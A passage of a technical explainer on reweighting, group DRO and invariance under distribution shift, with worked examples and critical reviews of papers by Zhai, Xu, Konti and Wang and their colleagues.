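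θ ← θ − η·(the sum over examples i of q_i·(θ·x_i − y_i)·x_i)

where q_i is the weight on example i. Whatever the weights, the change in θ is a combination of the inputs x_i. The total change since the start is therefore also such a combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination, added to the starting point, fits every example perfectly. So if the training loss goes to zero, θ must converge to that one solution. The weights affect the path but not the end point.

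A small example shows why this solution can be bad. Suppose ten photographs are labelled 1 for cows and −1 for camels. The background input is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. It matches the label in nine photographs, which form one environment, and differs from it in the tenth, which forms another. Each photograph also has its own input for an incidental detail, which is 1 for that photograph and 0 for the others. The model has 11 coefficients.

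When training starts from zero, the only perfect fit it can reach has a background coefficient of 8/11, or about 0.73. The coefficients on the incidental details have size 3/11 for the nine matching photographs and 19/11 for the mismatched one, so the model memorises the exception. On new photographs without these details, it relies on the background alone and misclassifies every cow on sand. ERM and group DRO both end up with this model.

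The training loss does go to zero if the step size is small enough. Let A be the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, λ the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between them, and q* the smallest weight on any example. For fixed weights, Zhai and colleagues require

η ≤ q*λ/A²

and each step then multiplies the weighted loss by at most 1 − ηq*λ. In the example, A is 20 and λ is 1. With ERM's weights of 0.1, the limit on η is 0.00025, and the loss halves at least once every 28,000 steps. In practice much larger steps would work.

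If the weights change during training, they must converge to positive limits, and the bound on η is four times smaller. Group DRO's weights converge if the risks fall to zero quickly enough, because the ratio of two weights changes only while their risks differ. But the proof that the risks fall to zero assumes that the weights converge. Zhai and colleagues checked this assumption only in experiments, including one on six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1.

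The argument extends to sufficiently wide networks because their parameters barely change during training, so they behave almost like linear models whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output at its initial parameters. For squared error, the reweighted network's predictions eventually differ from ERM's by at most a term of order 1/width^{1/4}, which is about 0.1 for a width of 10,000, ignoring constants.

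Classification usually uses the logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the coefficients grow without limit. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction of the coefficients converges to that of the classifier that keeps the training examples as far as possible from its decision boundary. This classifier doesn't depend on the weights. The proof doesn't extend to wide networks without regularisation, because the linear approximation breaks down as the parameters grow. The theory therefore doesn't strictly cover Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers and doesn't rule out group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds under the usual settings.

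### How much regularisation it takes

A ridge penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² makes the solution depend on the weights, but a small penalty has little effect. The background coefficients below are for the photograph example, with half the squared error as the loss.

| μ | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

At μ = 1, ERM misclassifies the mismatched training photograph, while group DRO classifies all ten photographs correctly. Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern with strong weight decay. But group DRO fits the labels poorly, since its predictions are only about 0.19 in size and the labels are 1.

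Zhai and colleagues prove a general version for wide networks with squared error. If the regularised network's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε, plus an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Reweighting can therefore make much difference only if regularisation noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

The end point still depends on where training starts and on which examples it uses. Zhai and colleagues therefore suggest pretraining on large data sets and collecting or generating more examples. They also point to losses that approach zero more slowly than the logistic loss. With these losses, the weights on the examples continue to influence the direction of a linear classifier.

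### Large steps on one environment at a time

A method that takes large steps on one environment at a time can behave quite differently. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, show that such training can remove spurious signals without any penalty. They study matrix sensing, where each input X is a d × d matrix of random measurements and the outcome is

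y = ⟨X, A* + A_e⟩

The brackets ⟨·, ·⟩ mean multiplying the matching entries of two matrices and adding up the results. The matrix A* is the same in every environment, while the spurious matrix A_e differs between environments. The model predicts ⟨X, UUᵀ⟩, where U is a d × d matrix of parameters that starts as a small multiple of the identity. For suitable X, this is a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. Each training step uses a batch of examples from one randomly chosen environment.

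Let c be the size of U in one spurious direction, and let ξ be the strength of the spurious signal in the current environment. While c is small, each step multiplies it by about 1 + ηξ, where η is the step size. Suppose ξ is 10 in one environment and −8 in the other, and η is 0.05. A step on the first environment multiplies c by 1.5 and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.6, so one step on each multiplies it by 0.9. After 50 steps on each, c has shrunk to about half a per cent of its initial size.

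Pooled training uses the average strength, which is 1, and multiplies c by 1.05 at every step until the model has learned the spurious signal. An invariant signal of strength 1 also grows by 5 per cent per step at first, under either method. Single-environment training therefore keeps the invariant signal and loses the spurious one, but in this example only for η above 0.025. With a smaller η, the multipliers nearly average out, and c grows as in pooled training.

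Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers A* for step sizes in the range

24/M2 < η < 1/(64·M1)

where M1 is an upper limit on the size of ξ, and M2 is a lower limit on its variance divided by one plus the size of its mean. The error is of order log(d)·√(d/n) for batches of n examples, when the number of signals and the limits M1 and M2 are held fixed. They also prove that pooled training converges to A* plus the average spurious signal.

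The range is empty unless M2 is more than 1,536 times M1. Since the variance of ξ cannot exceed M1², M1 must also be above 1,536, while the invariant signal has strength 1. Far less variation was enough in the simulations, where η was 0.05 and ξ was either 1 − M or 1 + M. The spurious signal disappeared once M reached about 5.

The theorem also requires the spurious signals to lie along the same directions in every environment, nearly at right angles to the invariant ones. Training must stop after a number of steps of order 1/η times the logarithm of one over the starting size. The updates multiply because of the product UUᵀ. In an ordinary linear model they add instead, so if training alternated between the two environments of the running example, the coefficient on X2 would move between values near the two environments' optima.

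This does not contradict Zhai and colleagues' result. No single model can fit all of Xu and colleagues' environments, so the training loss never reaches zero. The environment weights also keep switching between 0 and 1 instead of settling.

### Recent comparisons

Zhai and colleagues cite two benchmark studies from 2021 in which methods for distribution shift mostly failed to improve on ERM in realistic applications, even with early stopping. This agrees with the DomainBed results for V-REx and IRMv1 described earlier. Newer papers report gains for extended versions of group DRO, mostly on small models or standard image datasets.

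Konti and colleagues used a small network to predict whether people in a US census data set earn more than $50,000, with six environments defined by race and income. Education levels were evenly spread in the training data but followed their natural distribution in the test data.

| Method | Average accuracy over environments | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Wasserstein DRO without environments | 0.52 | 0.03 |
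| Group DRO | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Konti and colleagues' method | 0.71 | 0.61 |

A model that always predicted the lower income would score 0.50 and 0, so ERM had learned little more than that. The gap of 0.05 between the last two methods in the worst environment is modest, given standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04 over ten runs. Konti and colleagues tried eleven values of their distance penalty and reported the best, while group DRO has no such setting. The model and the weights both had a step size of 0.1, but Lin and colleagues' theory requires a far smaller step for the model.

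*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also allows for uncertainty within environments. The change it permits within an environment is proportional to 1/√n_e, so smaller environments get more protection, as in Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment. When the smallest environments also changed between training and test, the method reached a worst-environment accuracy of 93.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 72.1 per cent on CelebA. Wasserstein DRO without environments did much worse at every radius tried.

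Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, combine an invariance penalty with larger weights on difficult examples inside each environment. The penalty resembles IRMv1 but uses the absolute value of the derivative instead of its square. In their hardest artificial test, a spurious feature matched the label in 99.9 and 90 per cent of training examples but in 20 and 0.1 per cent of test examples. An invariant feature matched the label in 80 per cent of examples throughout. Averaged over three runs, worst-group accuracy was 68.4 per cent when the penalty used the reweighted risks and 60.5 per cent when it used the unweighted ones. Both are versions of the same method, so the difference doesn't measure an improvement over ERM.

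None of the experiments in these three papers trains a large language model on several domains. Sagawa and colleagues used BERT, which is much smaller than current language models.

Wang and colleagues also prove that their training converges, but the proof requires step k to be no longer than 1/k^p, with p above 1. For p = 2, the parameters can move a total distance of at most about 1.64. Under any such bound, the parameters must converge to some point, but that point may not be stationary for the objective.
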